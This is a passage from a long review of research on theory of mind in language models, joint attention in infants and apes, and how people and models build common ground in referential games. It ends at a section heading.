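In 2025, Matthew Riemer and colleagues raised another objection to tests of this kind. As Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *EnactToM*, Riemer's group distinguishes literal theory of mind, the ability to report someone's mental states when asked, from functional theory of mind, the ability to use inferences about another's mind to choose one's own actions. A person who knows that Maxi expects his chocolate in the blue cupboard will usually also know where to wait for him. Riemer and colleagues argued that the standard tests rely on this consistency, although models often lack it.

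Early models often failed to predict the actions of characters whose beliefs they could report. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) gives results for stories about what characters believe and do. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and does not see a coworker replace it with almond milk. When a character's belief was false, GPT-3.5 identified the belief in 69% of cases but predicted the resulting action in only 19%. Guessing would give 50%, so GPT-3.5 usually predicted what someone who knew the truth would do. GPT-4 scored 98% on beliefs and 81% on actions.

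Yuling Gu and colleagues built a test called SimpleToM to measure this gap. It has separate questions about what a character knows, what she will do and whether her behaviour was reasonable. In one example, a shopper takes a carton of milk to the till without knowing it has gone sour. A model may correctly answer that she doesn't know, yet predict that she will complain instead of paying.

*Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer models on nine benchmarks, including SimpleToM. On SimpleToM, GPT-5.6-Luna scored 49.7%, no better than guessing between two options, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 67.0%. Across all nine benchmarks, GPT-5.6-Luna averaged 70.9% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 65.4%, while GPT-3.5, from 2023, averaged 71.6%. The test format, which required models to return only the label of an option, is a likelier explanation for this than three years without progress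 in theory of mind, because these models perform very differently on other tests. Stronger models were also available by then, so the results are a poor guide to what the best models can do.

### Planning what someone else will believe

A more demanding test is to make someone believe something. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave models goals such as making a character believe that an object is in a room when it is somewhere else. The model could only move objects and send people in and out of rooms, so it had to let the character see the object in that room, send her out and then move it. Some goals were second-order, such as making one person wrongly believe that another held a certain belief.

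For each goal, the researchers also wrote a story in which the same beliefs arose and asked the models questions about it. These percentages for the 440 tasks involving false beliefs come from their counts of passes and failures.

| Model | Answered every question about the story | Brought about the beliefs by acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
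| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |

Three of these models show the gap that Riemer and colleagues described, but GPT-5 does not. A group of 40 people who did the tasks with a click-and-drag display scored above Claude Sonnet 4.5 and below GPT-5 on acting. Slater and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may be better at tasks in this format because developers increasingly train models as agents. If so, the gap is not a fixed limit on what models can learn from text and further training.

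People still performed more consistently than GPT-5 across settings. When the researchers set the same goals in a hotel, a hospital, a military base, a government building and a wedding reception, GPT-5's success rate varied with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for the human participants. Only the names and places changed, so GPT-5's success rate should have varied less if it relied on a single general skill. The tasks were also simpler than real life, because the characters always went where the model sent them and never wondered why.

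In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play an economic game as an employee who can work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to the player's choices and took account of how the player might respond. GPT-5 earned about as much as the human players, while GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a DeepSeek model earned much less.

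When the researchers had these weaker models predict the employer's next choice before making their own, all three earned more, and GPT-4.1 caught up with people. GPT-4.1 could apparently have reasoned about its opponent all along but did not do so without a prompt. This explanation fits the other two less well, because DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse. Higher earnings can therefore have other causes, and groups that switched more often between working and shirking also tended to earn more.

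Researchers used rock-paper-scissors to test recursive theory of mind. Some opponents did not model the player, some predicted the player's moves, and others also accounted for the player's predictions of their own moves. GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned as its opponents became more sophisticated, and it did better than people. This is strong evidence of functional theory of mind, because the right depth of reasoning depends on the opponent and a memorised answer would not help.

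### Teams in a simulated house

Juneja and colleagues placed teams of models in a simulated house. Each model knew things its partners did not, could enter only some rooms and could send only a few messages. For example, one model might know which cabinet an object belonged in, while only another could carry it there. To check that the tasks were physically possible, the researchers first ran them with all the private information shared among the models, and kept only the tasks the models then solved. They also asked the models afterwards what their partners knew. The table shows average results for four of the seven models on two sets of tasks.

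| Model | Standard tasks completed | Belief questions, standard tasks | Hard tasks completed | Belief questions, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

None of the seven models succeeded in all three attempts at any hard task, although on average they answered 45% of the belief questions about those tasks correctly. Juneja and colleagues see this as a sharp gap between reporting beliefs and acting on them. But low completion rates were to be expected, because an AI system created the tasks by imitating earlier ones, and 90% of its examples for the hard set were tasks that models had failed. On the standard tasks, both Gemini models showed the opposite pattern, completing more tasks than they answered belief questions about.

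The researchers examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination over which model had which information. In one case, the model with information about which cabinet was right shared it only after its partners had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong one. The models often had the important fact and partly tracked what information their partners had, but did not pass the fact on in time. Part of the difficulty is coordinating under mutual knowledge, which requires more than working out what one other person believes.

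### Probes for a character's belief

Behaviour alone cannot show how a model arrives at its answers, so some researchers have examined models' internal activity. Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes, like Kwon's, on the internal activity of Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They gave the model stories like the one about Noor, each followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk". They trained one set of probes to detect whether the statement was true, and another to detect whether the main character believed it.

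A probe could detect the truth from many attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. It could not detect the character's belief from most heads, but it could from a small group in the middle layers, with over 80% accuracy. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found that many attention heads in a model that handles video also carried information about the main character's belief.

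A probe can find information that the model never uses. Zhu and colleagues therefore changed the activity of selected heads along the directions that the probes had found. Mistral's accuracy on questions about false beliefs rose from 33% to 66%, while changes in random directions had no effect. Its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%. The model had evidently represented the difference between the character's belief and the truth but did not use it properly, much as Kwon's models detected what a user wanted but did not act on it.

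### The lookback mechanism

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how several models get from a story to an answer. Their main experiments used Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta. Suppose that Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and that someone asks what Carla believes is in the cup. The model does roughly the following:

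1. It gives each character, container and drink a label for its order of appearance. Carla is the second character, the cup is the second container and coffee is the second drink.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels for Carla and the cup together with the label for the drink.
3. When it reaches the question, it copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the last position in the text, where it has to produce an answer.
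4. It looks back for the place where those two labels occur together and retrieves the label "second drink".
5. It uses that label to look back again and retrieve the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call this pattern a lookback. It resembles looking up a book's shelf number in a library catalogue and then using that number to fetch the book. They suggest that predicting text would favour this method because a model processes each part of a story before it has the later text or questions, so it helps to store information in a form that it can retrieve when needed.

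They tested the account by copying the model's internal activity from a second story into the original. In the second story, the characters came in the opposite order and the drinks were new, so the right answer was the first drink, tea. When they copied activity at the last position from a late layer, the model answered "tea" to the original question in all 80 cases, because it had already retrieved the word by that layer. When they copied it from certain earlier layers, the model answered "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but the wrong answer to both stories. One would expect this if those layers carried the label "first drink" and not yet the drink itself. A model that simply associated Carla with coffee would be unlikely to make this error.

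In another version, the story states that one character can see what the other does, and the model creates another label at that sentence. When it processes later words, the model uses this label to retrieve information about the observed character, which lets it add what that character did to the observer's beliefs. The researchers are less sure what information it retrieves. They also studied only short stories with a fixed structure and analysed cases that the model had answered correctly, so their findings explain how belief tracking can work but not how often it does.

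### Beliefs without a special store

Steele and colleagues asked where a model separates a belief from a fact when both are in the text, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found that the model stored values such as "blue" in the same place for beliefs and facts. Changing what was stored there altered answers about reality as strongly as answers about Anna's belief. A separate mechanism, active where the question is asked, selected whether the answer came from Anna's belief or from reality. The model used the same storage whether the text stated Anna's belief or the model had to work it out from what she had seen.

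These models apparently track beliefs with general machinery for keeping track of information, selecting the point of view as needed, rather than with a store reserved for beliefs. Steele and colleagues conjecture that the same machinery also handles fictional and hypothetical situations. This resembles the de Villiers' proposal that mastering clauses after "thinks that" gives children a format for beliefs that differ from reality. However, the evidence comes from a few simple sentence patterns and does not cover how a model predicts what Anna will do.

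Looking back at the text when a question comes up may have disadvantages in long conversations. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) tested six older or smaller models on dialogues in which someone changes their mind. For example, a customer assumes that a restaurant takes same-day bookings and then learns that it requires a day's notice. The models were good at identifying the person's current belief but much worse at recalling the earlier one. In people, too, new information can interfere with memory of the old. An assistant with this weakness might misunderstand why a user made an earlier decision.

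### Causal model or reliable use

Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, suspected that difficult tests mostly measure whether a model can keep track of events. They had GPT-4o translate each story into a list of simple actions, such as opening a cupboard or telling someone something. A conventional program then worked out the state of the world after each action, and GPT-4o used this record to answer the question. Its accuracy rose from 61% to 88% on a test about household activities, compared with 83% for people, and from 42% to 89% on a test involving several people, compared with 94% for people.

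Yi and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was keeping track of events rather than reasoning about beliefs. But their program also recorded what each character had seen and heard. Working that out is a large part of reasoning about beliefs in a false-belief task, so the program did some of that reasoning for the model. The researchers examined 40 of the remaining errors and found that 27 came from reasoning about beliefs or hypothetical situations and 13 from mistakes in the record. In one error, the model inferred that a woman who had seen a bag of chips and left it there was looking for chips.

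Researchers disagree about whether a model that reliably gives the right answers in this way has a theory of mind. De Haan and colleagues treat acting as if one has a skill as equivalent to having it. Muchovej and colleagues require a causal model because, without one, users can't expect sensible judgements in situations far from the training data. The flower on the chest and GPT-5's inconsistency between a hotel and a hospital support their concern, since a model that understood why seeing leads to believing should handle both.

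Their standard is demanding, though, and nobody has shown that apes meet it. Muchovej and colleagues note that the debate about other primates has focused on which mental states these animals can represent and has neglected whether they have a coherent and consistent theory. People also rely on habits and stereotypes to predict one another, and may be less consistent than the standard assumes. An agent that predicts others correctly in nearly every situation it meets gains most of the practical benefits of a causal model, including the ability to work out what a speaker means.

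The internal evidence shows that, in simple cases, models work out who saw what by a method that carries over to new names and objects, which makes it hard to argue that they only match words to familiar stories. It does not establish that they have a general understanding of how beliefs and desires combine to produce action. GPT-4o's results fit this division, since its inferences about beliefs carried over between fruit and films far better than its predictions of actions or inferences about desires. GPT-5's planning and its play against adaptive opponents suggest that later models are better at connecting beliefs to action, but no one has yet given them the consistency test that GPT-4o failed.

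Belief tracking seems harder for language models to learn than grammar. Steele and colleagues found that models with 7 billion parameters could reliably work out a character's belief from what she had seen, while models with 3 billion could not, even though the smaller models already write grammatical sentences. The social account would lead one to expect grammar to come first. But the larger models learned to track beliefs with the same kind of training, as Cantlon and Piantadosi's capacity account predicts.

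## Joint attention and common ground in infants and apes

Joint attention requires both people to take part, whereas one person can work out what another believes without the other noticing. Laing (2026), in *Is joint attention an essentially communicative relation?*, illustrates the difference with John and Jane, who sit in a lecture theatre while a spaniel plays outside. In one version, John watches the dog and Jane secretly keeps track of what he does. John notices her but pretends not to, and Jane notices that too. Each knows a lot about the other's attention, yet they are not watching the dog together. In the other version, Jane catches John's eye, he nods towards the dog and they smile at each other. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what this exchange of looks adds.

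### Common knowledge and its regress

One answer is that it brings everything into the open. The technical term for facts that are fully in the open is common knowledge, the strictest form of common ground. If E*p* stands for "everyone involved knows *p*", then *p* is common knowledge when every statement in an infinite series is true:

- E*p*: everyone knows *p*.
- EE*p*: everyone knows that everyone knows *p*.
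- EEE*p*: everyone knows that everyone knows that everyone knows *p*.
- And so on without end.

When John and Jane watch each other secretly, the series breaks off, because John does not know that Jane has seen through his pretence.

Higher levels can matter when people have to coordinate. Suppose Ann and Ben have arranged to meet at a café, but Ann texts Ben that she would rather meet in the park, and their phones sometimes lose messages. If Ben receives the text, he knows about the park, but Ann does not know that he knows, so he replies. If the reply arrives, Ann knows that Ben knows, but Ben cannot tell whether it arrived. If it got lost, Ann may go to the café in case he is waiting there. She therefore confirms, but then she cannot tell whether her confirmation arrived. Each message adds one level, but Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proved in 1990 that no number of messages can produce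 common knowledge if the messages might get lost.

In practice, Ann and Ben would stop after a reply or two, because the remaining risk is small. If they had agreed on the park face to face, they would have avoided this risk entirely, even though they could not have worked through every level of the series, which never ends. Infants are harder to explain, because they begin to engage in joint attention at nine to twelve months, years before they can pass tests of second-order belief.

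In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis proposed that common knowledge comes from a shared situation that reveals itself to everyone in it. Ann and Ben's conversation is such a situation, for three reasons:

- Both have reason to believe that the conversation took place.
- The conversation indicates to both of them that they both have reason to believe this.
- The conversation also indicates to both of them that they will meet in the park.

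If each person assumes that the other reasons in the same way, they can work out any level of the series they need, though they usually need none. Logicians can write this as C*p* = E(*p* and C*p*), which means that *p* is common knowledge when everyone knows both *p* and that *p* is common knowledge. Because the definition refers to itself, it can replace the infinite list of levels.

Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall (1981) described the main kinds of evidence on which people base common ground. People may be looking at something together, have talked about it, or belong to a community whose members all know it. Two Londoners, for example, can assume that both have heard of the Thames. A language model that exchanges only text with a user has to rely on conversation and shared community knowledge.

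Lewis's solution removes the infinite series, but it still requires people to see that a situation gives someone else a reason to believe something, which is a lot to ask of a one-year-old. Tomasello has written that infants do not do the recursive thinking explicitly, and that the structure of joint attention means infant and adult know together what they are attending to. Laing objects that this leaves unclear what doing such thinking implicitly would involve.

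Laing argues that joint attention is a simple form of communication, which begins with eye contact. He compares eye contact to a handshake, which requires both people to take part. If one person's hand goes limp, the other is merely shaking it. When two people meet each other's eyes, they likewise hold each other's attention in a single act that neither could perform alone. John and Jane avoid eye contact when they watch each other secretly. People tend automatically to look at anyone who is looking at them, and then to look where that person looks next. An infant could therefore come to share attention with an adult without recognising any intention.

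This explains how a one-year-old could manage joint attention, but it explains less of how eye contact leads to the knowledge adults rely on when they make plans. It also weakens the case that joint attention was hard to evolve, because apes look into each other's eyes too.

### Pointing to share

Infants start to coordinate their attention with a partner's at around three to six months. Rechele Brooks and Andrew Meltzoff found in 2005 that infants of 10 or 11 months followed an adult's head turn when her eyes were open but not when they were closed, while younger infants did not make this distinction. By nine months, infants hold up objects to show them to people, and at around 12 months they begin to point. At that age they can also usually use an adult's pointing to find a hidden toy, as Behne, Liszkowski and colleagues (2012) found in *Twelve-month-olds’ comprehension and production of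 pointing*.

It is hard to tell what an infant wants when pointing at a puppet across the room. Liszkowski, Carpenter and colleagues (2004), in *Twelve-month-olds point to share attention and interest*, tested four possibilities with 75 infants who had already begun to point. Puppets and lights appeared out of reach in the windows of a large screen. Whenever an infant pointed, an adult reacted for ten seconds, and each infant got only one kind of reaction. Liszkowski (2005), in *Human twelve-month-olds point cooperatively to share interest with and helpfully provide information*, gives the averages.

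| Adult's reaction | Events at which infants pointed | Points per event | Looks to the adult per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked back and forth between event and infant, talking excitedly about the event | 70% | 1.07 | 0.28 |
| Looked only at the infant, talking excitedly about the infant | 50% | 1.23 | 0.33 |
| Looked silently at the event | 50% | 1.23 | 0.77 |
| Ignored both | 40% | 1.19 | 0.44 |

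Infants pointed at the most events when the adult attended to the puppet and responded to them about it. When she reacted in any other way, they were more likely to point again at the same thing, making about 20 repeated points per 100 events rather than about 7, though most infants still pointed only once. Infants who pointed only for their own benefit would not have cared how the adult reacted. If they wanted attention for themselves, it should have been enough for her to gaze at them and chat about them. If they wanted only to direct her gaze, it should have been enough for her to look at the puppet.

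In a follow-up that Liszkowski describes, the adult turned to where the infant was pointing, but a barrier blocked his view, and he talked with delight about a piece of paper stuck to the barrier. Infants pointed again in half of these trials, compared with 30% when he could see the object and was delighted by it. When he saw the object but sounded bored, they pointed again in only 20%, although they also pointed at fewer events overall. Infants therefore seem to distinguish an adult who has not seen what they pointed at from one who has seen it and is not interested.

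It is less certain what infants want from the adult's response. *Who Leads and Who Follows?* (Perapoch Amadó, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 12-month-olds pointed more when the adult told them something new about the object than when she only shared their interest. In another, 16-month-olds pointed more for an adult who named objects competently than for one who seemed ignorant. Pointing may therefore be partly a way of asking questions. Infants who point to learn something still have to direct someone's attention, but they need not value the shared experience for its own sake, as Tomasello believes infants do.

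### Remembering what they have shared

Infants also use past joint attention to interpret new gestures, as in the clean-up experiment that Tomasello describes. *Infants use shared experience to interpret pointing gestures* (Liebal, Behne and colleagues, 2009), the original report, shows a modest effect. Of 30 infants aged 14 months, 11 put the toy away when the partner who had been tidying up with them pointed at it, and 5 did when the other adult pointed. At 18 months the figures were 14 and 8. At each age, six infants tidied up only for their partner, and none only for the other adult. Shyness is unlikely to explain the difference, because the infants had played with both adults beforehand.

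Liebal and colleagues also ran a harder version. An infant did a puzzle with one adult until they found that the last piece was missing, then tidied up with another adult. One of the adults then pointed at an orange triangle that could have been either the missing piece or something to put away. Most 18-month-olds used it in the activity they had shared with the adult who pointed. If the puzzle partner pointed, they stopped tidying up and took the triangle to the puzzle. Infants of 14 months also often used the triangle in one of the activities, but their choice didn't depend on who had pointed. Liebal and colleagues suspect that remembering two new activities and two partners was too much for them.

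There are two reasons to doubt that infants simply associate an adult with a game, without remembering that they played it together. First, both adults were in the room when one of them pointed. Second, in a study by Henrike Moll and colleagues (2008), an adult held out her hand towards three objects and asked a 14-month-old to give her "it". The infants tended to choose the object they had shared with her in a special way, but not if they had only watched her explore it by herself. If they had relied on an association between the adult and the object, they should have chosen it in both cases.

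By 18 months, infants also use shared experience to decide what to point at. Liebal, Carpenter and Tomasello, in *Infants' Use of Shared Experience in Declarative Pointing*, found that infants who had enjoyed a certain kind of thing with an adult later pointed out a picture of it to that adult, but not to someone else. The results for 14-month-olds were mixed. Infants thus seem to get better at tracking common ground with particular people during the same months in which most children say their first words.

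### Shared looking in free play

In most of these experiments, an adult does something unusual and waits to see how the infant responds. But in ordinary play, infant and parent shift their attention every few seconds, often with no clear signal. Perapoch Amadó and colleagues filmed 24 infants aged 5 months and 24 aged 15 months as they played with their mothers at a table with three toys. They then recorded frame by frame where each infant and mother looked.

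The older infants looked at their mothers about six times a minute, twice as often as the younger ones, and spent longer periods looking at the same toy as their mothers. But looking at the mother did not seem to cause these periods. Neither mother nor infant was more likely to follow the other's gaze to a toy if the other had looked at them first. At both ages, mothers more often joined infants in looking at a toy than led them to look at one.

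Chen Yu and Linda Smith found in 2017 that when infants of 12 and 18 months followed a parent's attention to an object, they used the parent's gaze less than 15% of the time. They usually followed the parent's hands. Two people who both watch hands and toys will often look at the same thing, even if neither thinks about what the other is attending to.

These recordings seriously challenge the view that whenever a mother and infant look at the same thing, both know they are sharing attention. They are a weaker challenge to the claim that infants are capable of joint attention, because Perapoch Amadó and colleagues counted any moment when mother and infant looked at the same toy, however brief. By that definition, Jane and John share attention even while she is watching the dog in secret. The researchers also did not analyse voices or pointing. An infant whose mother is sitting opposite, talking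 about a toy, may not need to check her face. Liszkowski notes that infants may simply assume that an adult understands them. At both ages, infants did look at their mothers more often when their mothers had joined them in looking at a toy, so they may have noticed whether their mothers were looking too.

### Joint attention and vocabulary

Joint attention could help children learn words by narrowing down what a word refers to. *Do the Eyes Have It?*, a systematic review, lists several studies that found a link, including one in which infants who were better at following gaze at 6 months had larger vocabularies up to the age of two. However, *Developmental Relationships Between Early Vocabulary Acquisition, Joint Attention and Parental Supportive Behaviors* cites a recent review by Astor and Gredebäck in which most studies found no link. The average correlation between pointing and language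 across 25 studies is only about .20.

Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers define joint attention. On an associative view, a child who hears "duck" while looking at a duck has all that is needed to connect the two. On a social view, the child also has to realise that the adult is talking about the duck. Sander, Çetinçelik and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Joint Attention*, compared two definitions that correspond to these views, using the same recordings of 39 one-year-olds playing with their mothers:

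- Gaze overlap requires both partners to look at the same object for at least half a second.
- Coordinated joint attention requires one partner to invite attention to an object by a look, touch, gesture or remark, the other to respond, and the first to acknowledge the response. Their shared attention then has to last at least three seconds.

The definitions identified very different events. Episodes lasted an average of 3 seconds under gaze overlap and 29 seconds under coordinated joint attention. The mothers named a toy 634 times, and 270 of those namings occurred during joint attention according to only one definition.

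The children said about 7 words on average at 12 months and about 31 at 15 months. Gaze overlap and the coordinated measures both helped predict vocabulary at 15 months, even after Sander and colleagues accounted for how many words the children already said and how often their mothers named things. But the coordinated measures improved a standard score of statistical fit by 138 points, compared with 10 for gaze overlap.

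The analysis makes the difference look more decisive than it is because it treated each of nearly 400 checklist words as separate evidence, although the words one child knows are not independent of one another. When the researchers used each model to predict the vocabularies of children it had not been fitted to, the coordinated model explained 62% of the variation on average and the gaze model 57%. Mothers who can keep up a half-minute exchange with a one-year-old may also differ from other mothers in ways that help children learn to talk.

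The study therefore gives some support to the social view but does not show that children need joint attention to learn words. Autistic children often point to request things but much less often to share interest, and many still become fluent speakers. Joint attention could have been essential for creating the first languages even if children can now learn an existing language with much less of it.

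### Apes that follow gaze

Chimpanzees follow others' gaze to places outside their view. If they see nothing interesting there, they look back at the other individual, and they stop following after this happens several times. Tomasello and Malinda Carpenter tested three young chimpanzees raised by humans and found that they resembled human infants in following gaze and understanding intentions. But the chimpanzees showed almost no sign of sharing attention. They sometimes looked at a person to check what she was doing, though not to share interest in something else.

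A related study compared these chimpanzees with children of 18 and 24 months. An adult began a task or game with them and then stopped. The children tried to get him to start again, while the chimpanzees never did and mostly tried to finish the task alone. Tomasello and Carpenter concluded that the children had formed a shared goal with the adult and the chimpanzees had not. However, three chimpanzees are too few to support a firm conclusion about the species, and they were tested on human tasks with a human partner.

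Carpenter and Tomasello had earlier found joint attention in language-trained chimpanzees and bonobos. They counted an ape as showing joint attention if it looked back and forth between an object and a person's face, a criterion common in studies of children. *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* calls this criterion very weak, because an ape may look up only to check that the person is still there or is not about to take the object away. But infants may look up for the same reasons. Better evidence of joint attention has to come from its later effects, as in the experiments on what infants have shared with whom.

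### Watching videos together

People feel closer to each other after watching a film together, and apes may too. Wolf and Tomasello (2019), in *Visually attending to a video together facilitates great ape social closeness*, found that chimpanzees and bonobos approached a person sooner if she had watched a video with them than if she had sat in the same place reading a book. In a second experiment, pairs of chimpanzees spent more time in the same part of a room after watching one screen together than after watching separate screens.

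This looks like shared experience, though each ape may have responded only to being near someone who was looking at the same thing. *Human children, but not great apes, become socially closer* (Wolf and Tomasello, 2020) tested whether it mattered that both partners knew they were watching together. Each participant sat behind an experimenter who was watching a video. In one condition, she turned and looked at the participant as the video began. In the other, she looked at the participant only when they met again afterwards. The participant could see what she was watching in both conditions, but only the look at the start showed that she knew they were both watching.

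The 64 children, aged two and a half to three, took 16.7 seconds on average to approach her if she had looked at them at the start, and 33.1 seconds if she had not. The 19 apes showed no such difference. Of all the comparisons between children and apes, this one comes closest to isolating the difference between the two versions of John and Jane, because only the timing of a look changed.

However, a sample of 19 could easily miss a small effect. Even among the children, the size of the effect was uncertain, with plausible values from about 2 to 30 seconds. An ape may also interpret a look from a human differently from a look from another ape. The result is good evidence that common ground matters to young children, but weaker evidence that it doesn't matter to apes.

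### Bonobos that resume an interrupted activity

Studies of apes interacting with their own species are harder to reconcile with Tomasello's view. Raphaela Heesen and colleagues (2020) interrupted bonobos during social activities such as grooming. The bonobos reliably resumed, and they were more likely to resume a social activity than one they had been doing alone. How much they communicated when they stopped and restarted depended on their relationship with the partner and on the role each had played. Heesen and colleagues took these findings as a sign of joint commitment.

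A 2021 study by Heesen's group analyzed more than 1,200 bouts of play and grooming among bonobos and chimpanzees in zoos. Bonobos exchanged looks or signals before playing about 90% of the time, and chimpanzees about 69%. Most interactions also ended with such an exchange, much as people say hello and goodbye.

A simpler explanation is that a bonobo goes back to its partner because it wants more grooming and enjoys grooming with a partner more than being busy alone. An animal can want an activity to continue without feeling obliged to anyone. Grooming and play also usually involve only the two partners, so they can show that apes coordinate with each other, but not that they share attention to some third thing, which is what a speaker needs a listener to do.

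Evan MacLean and Brian Hare (2013) studied chimpanzees and bonobos passing a ball back and forth with a person. When the game stopped, the apes tried to restart it. This conflicts with the finding that chimpanzees never try to re-engage a partner, so that finding may have depended on the animals or the tasks. When the partner was another ape, however, they preferred to play with the object alone. Apes may be able to join a shared game when a willing human makes it easy, but have little inclination to start one among themselves.

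### The argument from culture

Tomasello replied to such studies in 2025 by pointing out that apes lack human-like cultures. This is a fair challenge to the strongest claims about apes, but it assumes that shared intentionality would be enough to produce such a culture. Apes might have a weak form of it, or they might have it but lack something else, such as the memory to learn many conventions or an interest in teaching their young.

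Apes may also have little need for shared intentionality. In Tomasello's account, it evolved because human ancestors came to depend on one another for survival. Apes that can find most of their food alone gain less from a partner who shares their goals, so natural selection may have done little to strengthen whatever ability they have.

Tomasello and Carpenter described shared intentionality in 2007 as a small psychological difference with enormous consequences. In their view, it transformed existing skills rather than creating new ones, for example by turning gaze following into joint attention. If that is right, and apes already have part of the capacity, the psychological change may not have been very improbable. The rare event could instead have been the change in circumstances that made human ancestors depend on one another.

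## Common ground between people and language models

Two people in the same room can establish common ground with a glance, but people who only talk or write to each other have to use words. Psychologists call this process grounding. It consists of confirming that one has understood, asking when one has not, repairing misunderstandings and agreeing on what to call things. A language model and its user usually exchange only text, so they have to rely on grounding too.

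### Names for things that have none

In 1986, Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs published an experiment that many later researchers have copied. Two people each had the same set of tangrams (abstract figures made of simple geometric shapes), but in different orders. One, the director, described the figures one at a time so that the other, the matcher, could arrange theirs in the same order. The pair repeated this with the same figures for several rounds.

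A director might start with "the one that looks like an orange dinosaur" and end up saying "the dinosaur". The matcher helps choose the name. As *Private Etymology* (2026) summarises the findings, partners propose, accept, expand, repair and replace descriptions until they find one that both can use. Susan Brennan and Clark later called the result a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between particular partners about how to describe something. In a 2003 study, listeners could be confused when a partner suddenly replaced an agreed name with a new one.

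A short name saves both partners effort, but it works only because of what they have already said to each other. When a pair uses fewer words each round without making more mistakes, they are probably building common ground.

### Twelve baskets

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this task with people and with GPT-5.2, which accepts images as well as text. They used photographs of baskets, which are hard to name. The director saw 12 baskets in a certain order, and the matcher had to find them in a larger set and arrange them in that order. The partners could exchange as many text messages as they liked, and they played four rounds in the same roles, with the same baskets in a new order each time.

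Of the 89 pairs, 32 consisted of two people and 18 of two copies of GPT-5.2. In 22 pairs a person directed the model, and in 17 the model directed a person. The participants knew that their partner would be either a human or an AI, but not which.

The human pairs' accuracy rose from about 80% to over 90%, and they used fewer words and turns as they went on. One pair tried several descriptions of a basket and had settled on "scary rodent" by the third round. Another referred to a basket as "the one we worked hard on last time", which would have meant nothing to anyone else.

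The pairs of models started better, at 92%, but fell to 77%. They used about 1,400 words in every round, roughly three times as many as the human pairs used in their first round. The directors kept giving long descriptions, and the matchers repeated these in full and asked for confirmation, where a person would just type "got it".

Mixed pairs of a person and a model did worse. When the model directed a person, accuracy started at about 85% and fell by about 15 percentage points a round. The model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, and it added details to descriptions that had already worked. Some human matchers asked questions at first and then seemed to give up. When a person directed the model, accuracy was the lowest of any group in the first round and did not improve, although these pairs exchanged the most words. In one of these games, the director adopted the model's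 phrase about a rabbit-shaped basket's little feet and stopped mentioning its red eyes, but the model brought the eyes up again.

The mistakes over the order make the fall in accuracy hard to interpret, because a director that loses its place in the list will mislead the matcher however well they understand each other. The length of the descriptions is better evidence that the models were not using common ground, since they could have shortened a description wherever it came in the list.

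GPT-5.2 also played with its reasoning switched off, because Zeng and colleagues wanted it to reply as quickly as a person would. They later tried higher reasoning settings with pairs of models, but ran each only once or twice.

| Reasoning setting | Correct, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Words, round 1 | Words, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (18 pairs) | 92% | 90% | 84% | 77% | 1,355 | 1,384 |
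| Low | 100% | 92% | 100% | 92% | 1,232 | 1,134 |
| Medium | 92% | 92% | 100% | 92% | 1,287 | 1,467 |
| High | 92% | 92% | 83% | 100% | 1,981 | 1,809 |

A single basket accounts for about 8 percentage points in one game, so the differences between the last three rows could easily be chance. But none of them shows the steady decline of the main experiment, so that decline may not occur in models that reason before they answer. The exchanges remained wordy, and no setting shortened them by even a tenth. Pairs of different models generally did worse than two copies of GPT-5.2. For example, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro finished at 50% whichever was the director.

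### Brevity on request

The design may also have contributed to the decline, because the models could reread the messages from earlier rounds but could no longer see the pictures. The model had only the words "scary rodent", whereas a person reading them would also remember which basket they described.

Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, kept the earlier pictures available and marked which choices had been right. Accuracy was then high throughout. They had also made other corrections to the program, so it is uncertain whether the pictures made the difference.

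They ran 40 games between copies of GPT-5.2 or of the newer GPT-5.5. They told the models either to write concise but informative descriptions or to write the shortest possible descriptions, with only one or two words in later rounds. With the first prompt, GPT-5.2 averaged about 1,250 words a round and GPT-5.5 about 710, and neither cut down much as the game went on. The second prompt reduced the totals by 63% and 76%, respectively. By the fifth round, GPT-5.5 described all 12 baskets in 33 words, and 97.5% of the choices were correct.

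GPT-5.5 could therefore use short, stable names, but it did not start doing so when the prompt merely asked it to be concise. The two prompts also differed in other ways, such as the format of the answers, which may account for part of the effect. People in these experiments start using such names without being told to. Speaking and typing take time and effort, so people have a reason to say less once a shorter description is enough. A model has no comparable reason unless its training provides one, and a long description is safer if extra words carry no penalty.

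### Partners who see things differently

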